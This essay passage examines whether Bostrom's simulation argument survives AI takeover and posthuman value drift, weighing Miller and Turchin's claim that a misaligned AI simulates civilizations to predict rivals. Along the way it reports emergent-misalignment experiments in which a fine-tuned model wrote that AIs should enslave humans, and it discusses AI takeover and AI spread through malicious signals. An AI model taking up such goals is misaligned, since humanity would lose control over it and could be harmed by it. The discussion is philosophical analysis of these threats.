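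This literature is about how much the minds suffer, but the simulation argument depends on whether their experiences are like ours, and in many near misses they would not be. For example, an AI might want as much happiness as possible. Sotala and Gloor discuss a suggestion by Shulman that civilizations might turn matter into computers designed to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy. Minds designed this way would not commute or worry about money, so, like the residents of Lyons's paradise, they would not be human-type observers. An AI that wanted human approval might likewise create the simplest minds that could approve of it, and have them do nothing else.

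Human-type observers are more likely when the AI's goal requires whole human lives. In one hypothetical case, an AI that was supposed to protect humanity might want to preserve human life exactly as it was in the year of the takeover. In another, an AI that was supposed to help people with their problems might want an endless supply of people who have problems. Such an AI would create people as an end in itself, so it would have no reason to stop when it had learned enough about them, and it could not replace them with a method that needed less computation.

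Bostrom's estimates allow a planet-sized computer to run 10^25 human minds at once. Over 50 years, those minds would have as much experience as the people in 100 trillion ancestor-simulations, so one AI with one such computer could match the unsimulated populations of 100 trillion civilizations like ours. If the simulated people lived in invented worlds, the AI would not strictly be running ancestor-simulations, and the second disjunct might remain literally true. But someone wondering whether they were simulated would still have reason to think so, because most people with experiences like theirs would be.

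Experiments on language models suggest that misaligned goals might be more human than the paperclip example implies. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan et al., 2025) reports that after OpenAI's GPT-4o was trained to write code with security flaws without telling the user, it sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) traces much of this kind of behavior to a pattern of activity inside the model that is also strong when it processes the words of morally dubious characters. Presumably because it learned from human writing, a model like this resembles a villain in a novel more than a paperclip maximizer, and if it wanted to rule over people, it would need people to exist.

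The experiments are only weak evidence about a superintelligence. A model's answer to a question may not reveal a stable goal, and an AI able to take over the world would probably have had much more training. Still, the experiments make it harder to assume that misaligned AIs will nearly always want something unrelated to people.

The second disjunct needs that assumption, or something close to it. Even if every civilization ended with a mature misaligned AI, half of all observers would be simulated if just one in a million of these AIs ran a million ancestor-simulations each. Misalignment therefore supports the second disjunct only if almost all misaligned AIs have goals that don't require human lives, and almost none has a lasting need to understand beings like us. Defeating humanity removes one such need, but an AI would still need to predict what other civilizations, and the AIs they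 build, will do.

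## A misaligned AI that simulates civilizations to predict its rivals

An AI that spreads through space may eventually run into others that are doing the same, and it would fare better if it knew beforehand what they were likely to want. Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, argue that our world probably exists for this reason. In their post on LessWrong, they propose that a misaligned AI, which they call a paperclip maximizer, runs a vast number of simulated histories. Each begins with biological life and ends around the time that life creates a superintelligence, so the AI learns which superintelligences evolved creatures tend to build. (They think it almost certainly wants something other than paperclips.)

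If this is right, AI takeover is evidence against the second disjunct, because even an AI with no interest in people would create enormous numbers of them to predict its rivals.

### The four premises

Miller and Turchin say that their thesis basically follows from four claims:

1. We are likely to create a paperclip maximizer.
2. Humans are not a very unusual technological species, so other species often create one too.
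3. Paperclip maximizers will devote significant resources to working out which superintelligences they will meet, because this knowledge helps with almost any goal.
4. We are most likely to be in whichever category of simulations contains the most conscious observers similar to us.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one civilization in 100 ends with a misaligned AI that matures, and each such AI simulates 10,000 civilizations, chosen to match the mix of species in the real universe. Most of the simulated species may be nothing like us, but species like us are equally rare among the real ones, so there are 100 simulated civilizations of human-type observers for every real one. If each simulation contains only the last eight billion people before the AI transition, 89 percent of all human-type observers live in simulations. Among those who live just before the transition, the figure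 is 99 percent.

Bostrom's figures suggest that such an AI could easily obtain the computing power. A commenter who defended the post conceded that it should have stated its assumption that each simulation uses very few resources. He compared the simulations to the long-range bombers that the United States sent to photograph Japan in the Second World War.

### Why it would simulate the builders

A superintelligence can have almost any goal, and the AI could not learn which goals are common just by listing the possible ones. Miller and Turchin argue that the space of possible evolved minds is far smaller than the space of possible superintelligences, so the AI should sample evolved minds first and see what they build. They do not explain why the space is smaller, but natural selection is the obvious reason. A species that builds computers must have ancestors that survived and reproduced for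 a very long time, and most imaginable minds would never have done so.

The AI would study some kinds of civilization more than others. A rival that arose early has had longer to expand and so holds more of the universe, which makes the civilizations that produce early rivals more important to study. Misaligned AIs can also differ from one another much more than aligned ones can. Miller and Turchin infer that the AI needs to simulate reckless species many more times than careful ones to get a large enough sample.

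In this version, the simulator avoids running the new superintelligence, which might find a way to influence the real universe. Other superintelligences might also regard simulating one of their kind as a hostile act. Simulating the people who build the superintelligence and inferring how it would behave is safer and takes fewer resources.

That inference is a weak point in the plan. If the simulator can tell what a superintelligence would do from its builders' last decisions, it can already predict very complicated minds without running them, and it may be able to predict the builders the same way. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues had put the stopping point slightly later. They thought a run that ended before the AI began to improve itself would miss the most interesting data, while one that continued long afterwards would need an enormous amount of computation, because the new AI would start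 its own simulations.

### What the forecast is for

Miller and Turchin suggest that the AI would use the forecast to decide how much of its resources to spend on military capacity. Suppose that defenses would take up a tenth of its resources, and that without them it would lose half if nearly all rivals were hostile and nothing if nearly none were. The AI thinks these two cases are equally likely. With no forecast, it should build the defenses and keep 90 percent, since going without them would leave it with 75 percent on average. With an accurate forecast, it builds them only if it needs them, and keeps 95 percent on average. The forecast is therefore worth 5 percent of its resources, which for an AI with thousands of galaxies would be enough to build a great many planet-sized computers.

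The AI might also want to trade. Miller and Turchin point out that superintelligences could avoid destructive wars, and even begin to trade before they met, if they could infer each other's values. A weaker AI would be especially keen to infer a rival's values, as a short story by Yvain (2011) illustrates. In the story, a newly created superintelligence reasons that an older one would see it as a nuisance and destroy it. It considers negotiating a conditional surrender, since in a few thousand years it could build weapons that would do the older AI immense damage. To know what terms the older AI would accept, it has to model that AI's goals.

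Some trading partners might be too far away to contact. Turchin and colleagues proposed that an AI would simulate the origins of other AIs to enable *acausal trade*, in which parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do. They also suggested that the AI might want to know what proportion of AIs are evil and could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

### Earlier versions of the idea

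Jaan Tallinn (2012), a founder of Skype, described a similar scenario in *Why Now?*, a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit. He imagines superintelligences that want to talk to each other but find light-speed signals too slow and travel too wasteful. Each one simulates many physically possible superintelligences and picks the most interesting as partners. If two of them simulate each other accurately, he says, the result could be indistinguishable from a real conversation. Unlike Miller and Turchin's AI, Tallinn's simulators have to run the superintelligences themselves, and he does not assume that they are misaligned.

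Turchin and colleagues combined this with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. They argued that every alien intelligence faces the same puzzle and could investigate it by simulating many possible civilizations to see how often they arise and what destroys them. In the LessWrong discussion *Dreams of AIXI*, a commenter considers aliens who find humanity at an early stage and simulate its future to predict what it will do. The 2025 post is more specific about who the simulator is and makes more claims about what we should see as a result.

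### What the thesis is supposed to explain

Miller and Turchin devote most of their post to features of our world that their thesis would account for. One is that our world contains beings who suffer without realizing that anyone is simulating them, and many people would consider it immoral to create such a world. Pandemics and genocides happen uncensored, and historical events end abruptly in ways that no storyteller would choose. Miller and Turchin take all this as evidence against simulators who want entertainment or who recreate their ancestors. A paperclip maximizer, being indifferent to suffering, would have no reason to remove it. But an unsimulated world would also have nobody to remove it, so suffering is evidence against kinder simulators without showing that there are any simulators.

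If the AI transition is the most important event in history, it is strange that we live so close to it. It is also strange that Miller and Turchin, and probably their readers, are among the few people especially interested in it. Neither fact is surprising on their view, because the simulator wants to learn how the transition turns out. It therefore fakes most of earlier history and creates most of its conscious people near the transition.

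Tallinn reached the same result in a different way. The superintelligences he describes save computing power by simulating any shared past only once. They run a history to its end, go back one step and change something, then go back two steps and change something else, so the history branches like a tree. The number of simulated moments therefore rises exponentially toward the end.

Unless histories split rarely, this explanation puts nearly all simulated observers within a few years of the transition. If each history splits in two every year, the final year contains about as many simulated moments as all the earlier years together, and only one simulated year in 16,000 falls 14 or more years before the end. Tallinn gave his talk in 2012, and nobody had built a superintelligence by 2026, so his audience would have been in a very unusual position. If histories split only every 20 years, half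 of all simulated moments fall within the last 20 years, and his audience was quite typical. A theory that allows either rate predicts little about how close to the transition we should be.

Miller and Turchin offer many smaller explanations:

- We see no aliens because a civilization that aliens controlled would not be worth simulating.
- We live early in the history of the universe because the rivals that arise early are the most important ones to predict.
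- Most of us believe that nobody is simulating us because people in the real world believe it, and the simulation has to match.
- We are racing to build a dangerous AI because the simulator runs fewer simulations of sane species.

They also cite the world's complexity, which a faithful model would need, and the simplicity of its physical laws, which would save computing power, though they admit that the second point counts against the first. A commenter thought the laws were not nearly simple enough. He would expect someone with a particular purpose to design physical laws to suit it, and ours require a vast amount of computation for any purpose he could think of.

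Another commenter predicted that a simulator trying to learn the most from each run would start more runs from situations where the outcome was uncertain. He compared this to testing a poker program by dealing 100,000 hands, playing each one 100 times, and then playing the 10,000 with the most variable results 1,000 times each. Such a simulator would create more people in histories that depended on events with nearly even odds, such as the bullet that missed Donald Trump by half an inch. It would also run fewer copies of any civilization that reliably moved toward one kind of AI.

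### When the simulation would end

Miller and Turchin predict that our simulation will end or reset after humans lose control to a superintelligence, or after we ensure that we never build one. It might end earlier if we guaranteed that we would build only one particular type. In each case the simulator would know what kind of superintelligence we would build, if any, and would have no further reason to simulate us.

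The simulator would also get an answer if alignment succeeded. One commenter, who found the thesis more convincing than any earlier simulation argument, said he now worried that somebody might shut us down even if we solved alignment. In 2019, Turchin and colleagues had more hopefully suggested that a benevolent AI that emerged in a simulation might merge with its creator. Another commenter noted that if humanity paused AI development temporarily, the simulator would have to wait.

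The paper calls its predictions falsifiable, but the one about the ending can be tested in only one direction. If people were still around long after losing control of AI, that would count heavily against the thesis, but if the prediction came true, nobody inside the simulation would be left to record it. The paper also predicts that the world may contain noticeable glitches, though none that affect which AI we build. A friend who works at OpenAI should therefore be less likely to notice or accept a real glitch than a friend at the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The paper gives no way for either friend to tell a glitch from an ordinary mistake.

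Some people fear that the simulators would switch us off as soon as we discovered them. Turchin and colleagues thought that undeniable glitches might have this effect but that philosophical speculation probably would not. A commenter on the 2025 post gave a better reason not to worry. Some influential people in real civilizations will also believe, wrongly but rationally, that they are simulated, and this belief may affect what kind of AI they build, so an accurate simulation has to include it. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019), a reply to a newspaper article that advised against looking for evidence, also argues that we have little to fear. It notes that simulators could react to our discovery only if something was monitoring us, which we should expect anyway.

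In July 2025 Miller and Turchin wrote *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, an open letter to the simulator. The letter appeals to the AI's self-interest rather than its conscience, arguing that humans, preferably with improved minds, could be useful to it. Humans might notice its blind spots, as researchers did when they made the Go program AlphaZero blunder by adding one or two meaningless stones. The AI could practice diplomacy on us before it met real aliens. The aligned AIs it met might also judge it partly by how it had treated creatures like us.

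The letter invites the simulator to send a discreet sign, ideally a large improvement in the authors' wealth, health or intelligence. A commenter pointed out that any such favor would spoil the forecast unless it was historically insignificant. The request is also hard to grant under the authors' own theory, because a simulator that saves resources by stopping before our AI exists would have to be persuaded that improved humans could teach it something its other simulations could not.

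### Whether a forecast needs conscious people

A misaligned AI might be able to predict its rivals with less computation by using models that contain no conscious people. Miller and Turchin include this possibility among eight reasons why they may be wrong, and several commenters argued for it. One noted that engineers don't simulate cars and airplanes molecule by molecule, because large-scale regularities reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude. An AI that only needed to know roughly what kind of AI humans would build could leave out details such as butterflies, and perhaps people's experiences as well.

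A commenter who liked the thesis replied, much as Bostrom does, that only the brains need to be simulated in detail. He guessed that 10^12 operations per second, or perhaps a hundred times that, would reproduce a person's decisions accurately enough. His estimate supports the view that simulations would take little computing power, but it doesn't show that their inhabitants would be conscious.

Greene argues in *Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018) that we should expect simulated people to be conscious. For them to behave as unsimulated people would, the processes that govern them must nearly match those of the human mind. This argument is convincing if the simulator wants each person to behave realistically. But a forecaster may care only about how often each kind of AI appears, and it could get that right even if individual people behaved unrealistically, as long as their errors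 averaged out.

The simulator might also compromise by simulating only a few people in full. Miller and Turchin allow that many apparent people may not be conscious, and a commenter suggested that only key decision-makers need to be. Turchin and colleagues estimated that roughly 1,000 people work on existential risks. If these are the only conscious people in each simulation, and one civilization in 100 ends with an AI that runs 10,000 simulations, there would be an average of 100,000 conscious simulated people per real civilization, compared with about 100 billion real people. Only about one human-type observer in a million would be simulated.

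The odds would be very different for those 1,000 people, because each kind of decision-maker would have 100 simulated copies for every real one. A nurse who knew she was conscious could conclude that she was not in one of these simulations, while an AI safety researcher could conclude that he probably was. This fits Miller and Turchin's remark that their readers' interest in AI is a clue that those readers may be simulated. The forecast could therefore give AI researchers good reason to think they were simulated even if the share of all observers in simulations stayed close to zero.

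### Whether rivals are worth simulating

The AI needs the forecast only if it expects to have rivals. Miller and Turchin concede that intelligent life may be so rare, and the universe expanding so fast, that a paperclip maximizer would be almost certain never to meet another superintelligence. In the example with the defenses, the forecast becomes useless if the chance of a meeting falls below 20 percent, because the AI would then forgo the defenses even if it knew that all rivals were hostile. If the defenses took only a thousandth of the AI's resources, the threshold would drop to 0.2 percent.

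The economist Robin Hanson thinks that expanding civilizations eventually meet. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Robin Hanson* episode, he describes a model in which they spread for a few billion years before meeting, then spend the next 100 billion years in contact. An AI that believed this would expect to have plenty of time to simulate its rivals before meeting them, and a great deal to gain from doing so. Even if no meeting were possible, acausal trade might give an AI a reason to run simulations, but only if it believed in trading with parties it could never observe.

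In a later post, *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (November 2025), Miller and Turchin argue that a misaligned AI could spread fastest by sending malicious radio signals. Aliens who followed the instructions in one would build a copy of the AI, which would then take over their civilization. They want humanity to send a warning first, telling any listeners not to run or build anything on instructions from Earth until they have verified that no malicious AI controls Earth. An AI that planned to send such signals would also want to know how aliens without a superintelligence would respond. Their response would depend on their evolved minds, so predicting it would give the AI a more direct reason to simulate such minds than predicting rival AIs does.

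Even an AI with many rivals might predict them without simulations. Miller and Turchin suggest that game theory might make all superintelligences predictable to each other, or that directly calculating which AIs evolved life creates might take less computation than simulating it. One commenter would prepare for war with an unknown superintelligence by building weapons and studying advanced game theory. He compared simulating the civilization that built the superintelligence to studying human psychology by watching the single-celled organisms that will someday evolve into humans. Game theory might well be enough to predict how rivals fight, since survival and resources are useful for almost any goal. It would be less helpful for trade, because what a rival will accept in a trade depends on what it ultimately wants.

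The AI would also learn less from each further simulation. With n simulations, its estimate of how common some type of AI is will usually be off by no more than about 1/√n, so 10,000 simulations would usually give the answer to within one percentage point. Making the estimate ten times more precise would take a million. Another commenter doubted that humans would build any AI that the simulators had not already seen. These points would limit how many simulations the AI runs, but a few thousand would be enough for simulated people to outnumber real ones, if the simulations contained whole populations of conscious people and AIs of this kind were reasonably common.

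### Whether we are typical

The argument uses our own prospects to estimate how often other civilizations lose control of AI. This works only if we are a fair sample of civilizations, and Miller and Turchin's own claim that the simulator runs fewer simulations of sane species is a reason to doubt that we are. If the claim is true, simulated people will see more recklessness around them than exists in the real universe.

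Suppose half of real civilizations handle AI carefully, but simulators run 100 reckless civilizations for each careful one. Almost everyone in a simulation would then see their own civilization heading for disaster. If they assumed they were typical, they would conclude that nearly all civilizations lose control of AI, when only half do. So the more simulators select reckless species, the less we can infer from our recklessness about how many misaligned AIs exist to run simulations. Miller and Turchin can treat our recklessness as evidence that misaligned AIs are common or as an effect of the simulators' choices, but each interpretation weakens the other.

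### How to count ourselves

The claim that we are probably among the most numerous kind of observer like us goes further than Bostrom's indifference principle. That principle is a rule for how confident we should be that we are simulated, once we know what share of observers are simulated. Nobody knows that share, because nobody knows whether AIs make such forecasts.

Some philosophers would use the *self-indication assumption* to fill the gap. Xu and Shulman (2021), in *The Simulation Hypothesis undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, define it as the view that you should think it more probable that you exist in worlds where more observers have your exact observations. Suppose you give even odds to two hypotheses. In the first, forecasting AIs create a million simulated copies of each real observer in a position like yours, and in the second, nobody simulates anyone. Bostrom's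 principle leaves you about 50 percent confident that you are simulated. The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by about a million, making you more than 99.99 percent confident. With this assumption, Miller and Turchin need hardly any evidence that AIs make such forecasts, which some people will take as a reason to distrust the assumption.

The most common kind of simulation may still account for only a minority of the people being simulated. If forecasting AIs ran 40 percent of all simulations of people like us, and three other kinds of simulator ran 20 percent each, a forecasting AI would be our most likely simulator, but we would probably be in a simulation run by one of the others. The paper grants that people may run huge numbers of simulations for other reasons. One commenter suggested that a civilization trying to solve philosophy might leave its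 simulated thinkers to work alone, because it feared that its own methods had blind spots and wanted to see where other traditions led. The paper also notes that if the universe is infinite, it may contain infinitely many copies of us both inside and outside simulations, and then there may be no fact about which kind is more common.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had posted much the same idea on Twitter, where he called it "a big pile of speculation". Asked why he didn't take it more seriously, he said that it rested on many assumptions and that he didn't trust this kind of reasoning about observers. He also thought a simulation would be most useful if it had the same physics as base reality, so he would act roughly the same way whether or not he was in one. That may be a good reason for Miles to continue his work as before, but it doesn't affect how many simulations there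 are.

### An aligned AI would want the same forecast

An AI's reasons for predicting its rivals mostly don't depend on its being misaligned. A commenter objected to the insistence on a paperclip maximizer, because an aligned AI that expanded quickly would also want to know what it would meet. It would have its makers to protect as well as its territory. Tallinn's superintelligences, which simulate each other to talk, could have almost any values.

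An aligned AI would have to decide whether the forecast justified making people suffer. One commenter thought it could fake most of the suffering and fully simulate only the people who directly influence AI development. He believed nearly all of them lead happy lives. An AI that refused to simulate anyone who suffered would have to rely on cruder methods. In the example with the defenses, if no other method worked, it would lose 5 percent of everything it owned by refusing, and its makers would have to care enough about simulated people to accept the loss.

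A misaligned AI would have no moral objection to simulating conscious people. If such simulations are the most efficient way to predict rivals, the second disjunct can be true only if almost every mature AI either expects no rivals or can't benefit from knowing about them. If models without conscious people work equally well with less computation, an AI could predict every rival it will ever meet without simulating any human-type observers.

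## Posthuman societies whose values have drifted

Even without an AI takeover, a civilization may leave its future to beings who want very different things from the people who built it. Such value drift could make the second disjunct true without any ban, if almost every posthuman in almost every posthuman civilization stopped wanting to run ancestor-simulations. Bostrom grants that this would take significant changes in motivation, but his 2003 paper doesn't explain what would cause them. Possible causes include competition between minds, people editing their own desires, and people handing over more and more of society to AI systems.

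### Competition that selects for productive minds

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a society of uploads, people whose minds run on computers after a machine has scanned their brains. Uploads can make many copies of themselves, and they can hand over arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives to specialized software. Those who insist on doing everything themselves enjoy it, but more efficient rivals displace them over time. The result could be a rich and complex economy in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but spend all their time on drab, repetitive work, because humor, art and friendship no longer help anyone to compete.

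Humans today have many desires that do little to spread their genes. Most men, for example, don't donate sperm as often as sperm banks would let them. Bostrom thinks such desires persist because evolution hasn't yet adapted us to modern conditions. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double within days. Unless somebody limited the copying, it would continue until the average upload could barely afford to run. This process should eliminate luxuries such as an interest in one's ancestors.

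Ancestor simulation might survive as a display of wealth. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because only a fit bird can sustain one, and Bostrom cites the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own property. Recreating 100 billion ancestors would be at least as impressive. But Bostrom doubts that posthumans would need such displays, since an auditor could inspect a client directly and certify their wealth or ability using far fewer resources.

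*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a less bleak version of this society, in which the uploads are called *ems*, short for emulations. Hanson expects that once about 1,000 people have been scanned and their copies compete for jobs, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware. Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive *clans*, each consisting of all the copies of one person. Hanson thinks brains are too complex to redesign much, so ems would probably keep human capacities but lose some of their inclination toward things like art, sex and parenting. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a *Scientific American* interview, that ems would have mostly the same range of desires as humans.

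A 2016 critique of the book, published on the economics website Econlib, argues that only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humans would be copied, and suggests that employers would choose the most "robot-like" ones. If they did, the desire to simulate ancestors might disappear when employers chose whom to scan, before anyone's mind had changed.

Ems who still wanted to run ancestor-simulations could rarely afford to. Hanson thinks it would usually cost too much even to fill a virtual world with intelligent characters. If a simulated person costs as much to run as an em, an em who earned four times their own running costs could pay for three more minds. An ancestor-simulation contains five trillion years of experience, so that em would need about 1.7 trillion years to finance one. A trillion ems who each contributed the equivalent of 1 percent of their running costs could finance one in 500 years.

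Some inhabitants of this world would be far richer. Hanson expects biological humans to stop earning wages and live on their investments. Their share of all wealth would fall, but their total wealth would rise fast. These retirees would be wealthy, independent people with human desires, and the second disjunct requires that almost no such people exist. Competition among workers would not remove them unless somebody also took their property.

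Bostrom uses the term *eudaemonic* for conscious agents who still have hobbies and friendships. They might lose everything to their competitors and die out, or they might survive in undiminished numbers while owning an ever smaller share of all resources. Bostrom regards both outcomes as disasters because the competitors use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. But only extinction would stop the eudaemonic agents from running simulations, though Bostrom doubts that they could protect their property in the long run.

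### Interest that fades with distance

In *Sim Argument Confidence*, Hanson argues that a further reason our descendants mostly won't choose to simulate us is that creatures who have adapted to a new environment will spend less on stories and games, and will prefer stories about creatures like themselves. Interest in the past also falls with cultural distance. He estimates that world population halves with each millennium back through the farming era, but that interest in stories and games about those times falls much faster. A commenter who checked Google's search trends found a less regular pattern, with ancient Rome, Egypt and Greece about as popular as the Renaissance.

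Nearly two decades earlier, in *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson also reasoned from what people simulate today, and expected our descendants to run historical simulations for several reasons, including intellectual curiosity. His two positions are compatible if posthumans run some simulations but seldom choose our period. In that case, many civilizations might still be interested in running ancestor-simulations, but those simulations would contain few people like us.

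The effect of fading interest depends on when a society acquires the computers needed to run simulations. Suppose a society with our current level of interest in our era would run a million simulations of it per century, and that this interest halves every century while the budget stays the same. If the society acquires the computers after 1,000 years, it will run about 1,000 simulations in the next century, 500 in the one after, and roughly 2,000 in total. If it acquires them after 3,000 years, it will probably never run any. If AI makes them available within a century, the society will still have most of its original interest.

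### Editing one's own desires

Posthumans might also change what they want on purpose. Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, an argument for brain emulation, expects some thinking beings to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms, and sees evidence that humans have already begun. A posthuman who thought the wish to simulate ancestors was silly could then remove it. Posthumans might think so because, as Bostrom's 2003 paper suggests, ancestor-simulations may have negligible scientific value for them, and direct stimulation of the brain's reward centers gives pleasure more efficiently.

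A posthuman historian might use the surviving records to work out how Napoleon could have won, without simulating soldiers. Where the records are lost, a simulation would show her only what might have happened. Bostrom's suggestion about science is less convincing for questions about how whole societies behave, if Saad is right that even a superintelligence could not calculate that behavior from fundamental physics.

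Stimulating a mind directly would produce pleasure with far less computing power than running an ancestor-simulation. The computing power needed for one simulation could instead keep a single mind in bliss for five trillion years.

But people often want things other than their own pleasure. Many parents would refuse a pill that made them feel as if their children were doing well. Likewise, a posthuman who longs to see old Vienna again may not be interested in an electrode that gives her the same pleasure. Easy access to pleasure would eliminate her wish only if she chose to edit it out, and she would need a reason to do that.

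People who wish they had different desires usually have desires that conflict, like smokers who want to stop wanting cigarettes. A posthuman who was tempted to run ancestor-simulations but thought them cruel might delete the temptation. Another who thought them a noble tribute to the dead might strengthen the desire to run them. The ability to edit desires therefore gives people more control over them without pushing everyone in the same direction.

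It could also change desires by accident. Bostrom warns in the 2004 paper that new mental capacities may combine in ways nobody can fully predict. He suggests *safety pacts*, in which you authorize trusted agents to undo a change if they believe it has altered you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself. Such pacts would slow drift, but they would protect a desire for ancestor-simulations just as much as any other desire.

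Direct stimulation might not remain popular for long if posthumans had to compete. According to Koene, a thinking being in a world of natural selection most needs a consistent reward mechanism oriented toward survival. Posthumans who settled for bliss and stopped working would tend to lose their resources to others who still had ambitions. Even if somebody protected their property, they would leave the rest of the universe to whoever wanted it.

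### Gradual loss of influence to AI systems

People might keep their desires but lose the means to act on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without any AI seizing power. They think economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, largely because these systems cannot function without humans.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy and pay for labor about 60 percent of national output, so businesses have to pay people and please them. If AI does nearly all the work, businesses will have less need to do either. States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be more like one funded by oil revenue, with less reason to listen to its citizens. Culture has depended on people too, since an ideology that destroys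 its followers usually disappears with them. If AIs can create ideas and pass them to one another, even an ideology disastrous for humans could spread.

Each AI might do exactly what its users ask while society drifts away from what people want. Attempts to correct one social system can also weaken another. For example, if the state shares out the income from AI, people have money to spend but become dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

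Whether ancestor-simulations are run depends on how far this process goes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a *relative* disempowerment, in which humans stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. If humans were still free to use their share, even a tiny one could easily make the second disjunct false. Suppose humans own one billionth of a civilization that has a million planet-sized computers. Their share would equal a thousandth of one computer, which could run dozens of ancestor-simulations every second even on Bostrom's highest estimate of the computation each one needs.

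In an *absolute* disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities because AIs had outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. They could not pay for simulations, so whether any were run would depend on how the AI-run economy used its computers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that it might devote nearly all its activity to calculations that humans couldn't understand, for goals unrelated to people. AI-run companies might simulate customers to test advertisements, but only while humans still had money to spend.

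AI could also change what people want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes human preferences as well as reflecting them. People who grew up among AI companions might have little curiosity about their ancestors, and those who were curious might be satisfied with less than a full simulation. The paper predicts that entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters could be abundant even if land and energy were scarce. Somebody could walk through Napoleon's Paris in such a world, and the Parisians would not have to be detailed copies of human brains.

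*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. If the decline of human institutions stopped that progress, the civilization might never become posthuman. It would then lower f_P, the fraction of civilizations that mature, and provide no evidence about f_I.

### A thousand independent groups

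Value drift might lead a particular posthuman to lose the desire to simulate ancestors, but the second disjunct requires nearly all posthumans to lose it. Drift would make that less likely if groups began with similar values and drifted independently, because their values would become more varied, raising the chance that at least one group would want something unusual.

Suppose a posthuman civilization consists of 1,000 groups, each with a 1 percent chance of wanting to run ancestor-simulations and the means to do it. If the groups are independent, the chance that none of them wants to is

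0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. Although each group is very likely to have lost interest, it is nearly certain that some group has not.

| Independent groups in each civilization | Chance that no group wants to simulate | Civilizations that simulate (f_I) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.996% |

The relevant number is how many groups decide independently, and it may be far smaller than the number of individuals. Hanson's world might contain trillions of ems, but copies of the same person would tend to want the same things, so his 1,000 clans are closer to 1,000 independent groups than to trillions.

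Even with a single group, f_I is 1 percent, which is still much too high for the second disjunct to be true. Fewer independent groups would lower f_I, but the chance that any given group wants to run simulations must also be far below 1 percent.

### Whether all groups drift the same way

A defender of the second disjunct can deny that the groups are independent. If they all compete for the same resources, they face the same pressure to give up whatever doesn't help them compete. Bostrom adds that groups might foresee being overrun by their rivals and give up their pastimes before it happened.

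This reply is weak because ancestor-simulations would use so little of a rich group's resources. Suppose a clan owns a planet-sized computer and runs one ancestor-simulation a year. Even on the highest estimate, this would take about 15 microseconds of the computer's time, or one part in two trillion of its yearly capacity. If this slowed the clan's growth in proportion, and its rivals doubled their resources every month, the clan's share of the economy would take more than 150 billion years to halve.

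Competition might still indirectly eliminate the desire to run ancestor-simulations. Posthumans who enjoy them may also enjoy long holidays, old books and idle conversation, which take much more time. Selection against leisure in general could then remove the interest in ancestors too. How often this happened would depend on whether posthumans could keep a hobby that takes little time without the other traits that now go with it.

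Shared technology could also push groups toward the same values. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that societies with AI advisors and reliable ways to modify themselves might converge. He doesn't think humanity's failure to converge so far is strong evidence against this, because conditions will change so much. He means the suggestion to cover different civilizations too, but it is easiest to picture within one, where everybody might consult the same few AIs.

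Human cultures may already be losing their independence from one another. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, another of Hanson's posts, argues that norms drift faster than they did centuries ago, selection between cultures is much weaker, and cultures vary much less. A world with one global culture would be closer to the first row of the table than to the last.

A shared culture would favor the second disjunct only if it moved away from ancestor-simulations, since a shared fashion for history could make all 1,000 groups want them at once. The culture's influence would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose it removes the desire from every group in 9,999 civilizations out of 10,000, and in the remaining one the groups drift independently. Then f_I is about one in 10,000, which is still too high for the second disjunct to hold if each interested civilization runs a million ancestor-simulations.

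### Drift under one decision-maker

Bostrom argued in 2004 that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could control the evolution of its inhabitants. If one country among many subsidized hobbies and friendships, countries that cared only about productivity would eventually outgrow it. A singleton would have no external rivals, so it could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and use the money to support eudaemonic minds.

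Bostrom's remedy for harmful drift would preserve the people most likely to want ancestor-simulations. It would therefore make the second disjunct less likely to be true, unless the singleton also forbade the simulations, as an aligned AI might.

If a singleton controls all the large computers, its values matter more than those of its inhabitants. At any given time, such a civilization has one set of values that might favor running ancestor-simulations, while a divided civilization might have 1,000. But the singleton's values may also change. Suppose they change 1,000 times, and each change has an independent 1 percent chance of making it want ancestor-simulations. The chance that it never wants them is again about 4 in 100,000. It wouldn't have to want them for long, because a planet-sized computer could run a million of them in seconds.

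Distance could split a singleton into many decision-makers, because the values of colonies around different stars might drift apart before messages from home could correct them. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and requiring that their descendants share it. As technology improved, colonists would have to check their descendants more and more strictly, so that the probability of defection approached zero. A singleton could also put off colonizing space until it could do this.

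### Fixing values before they drift

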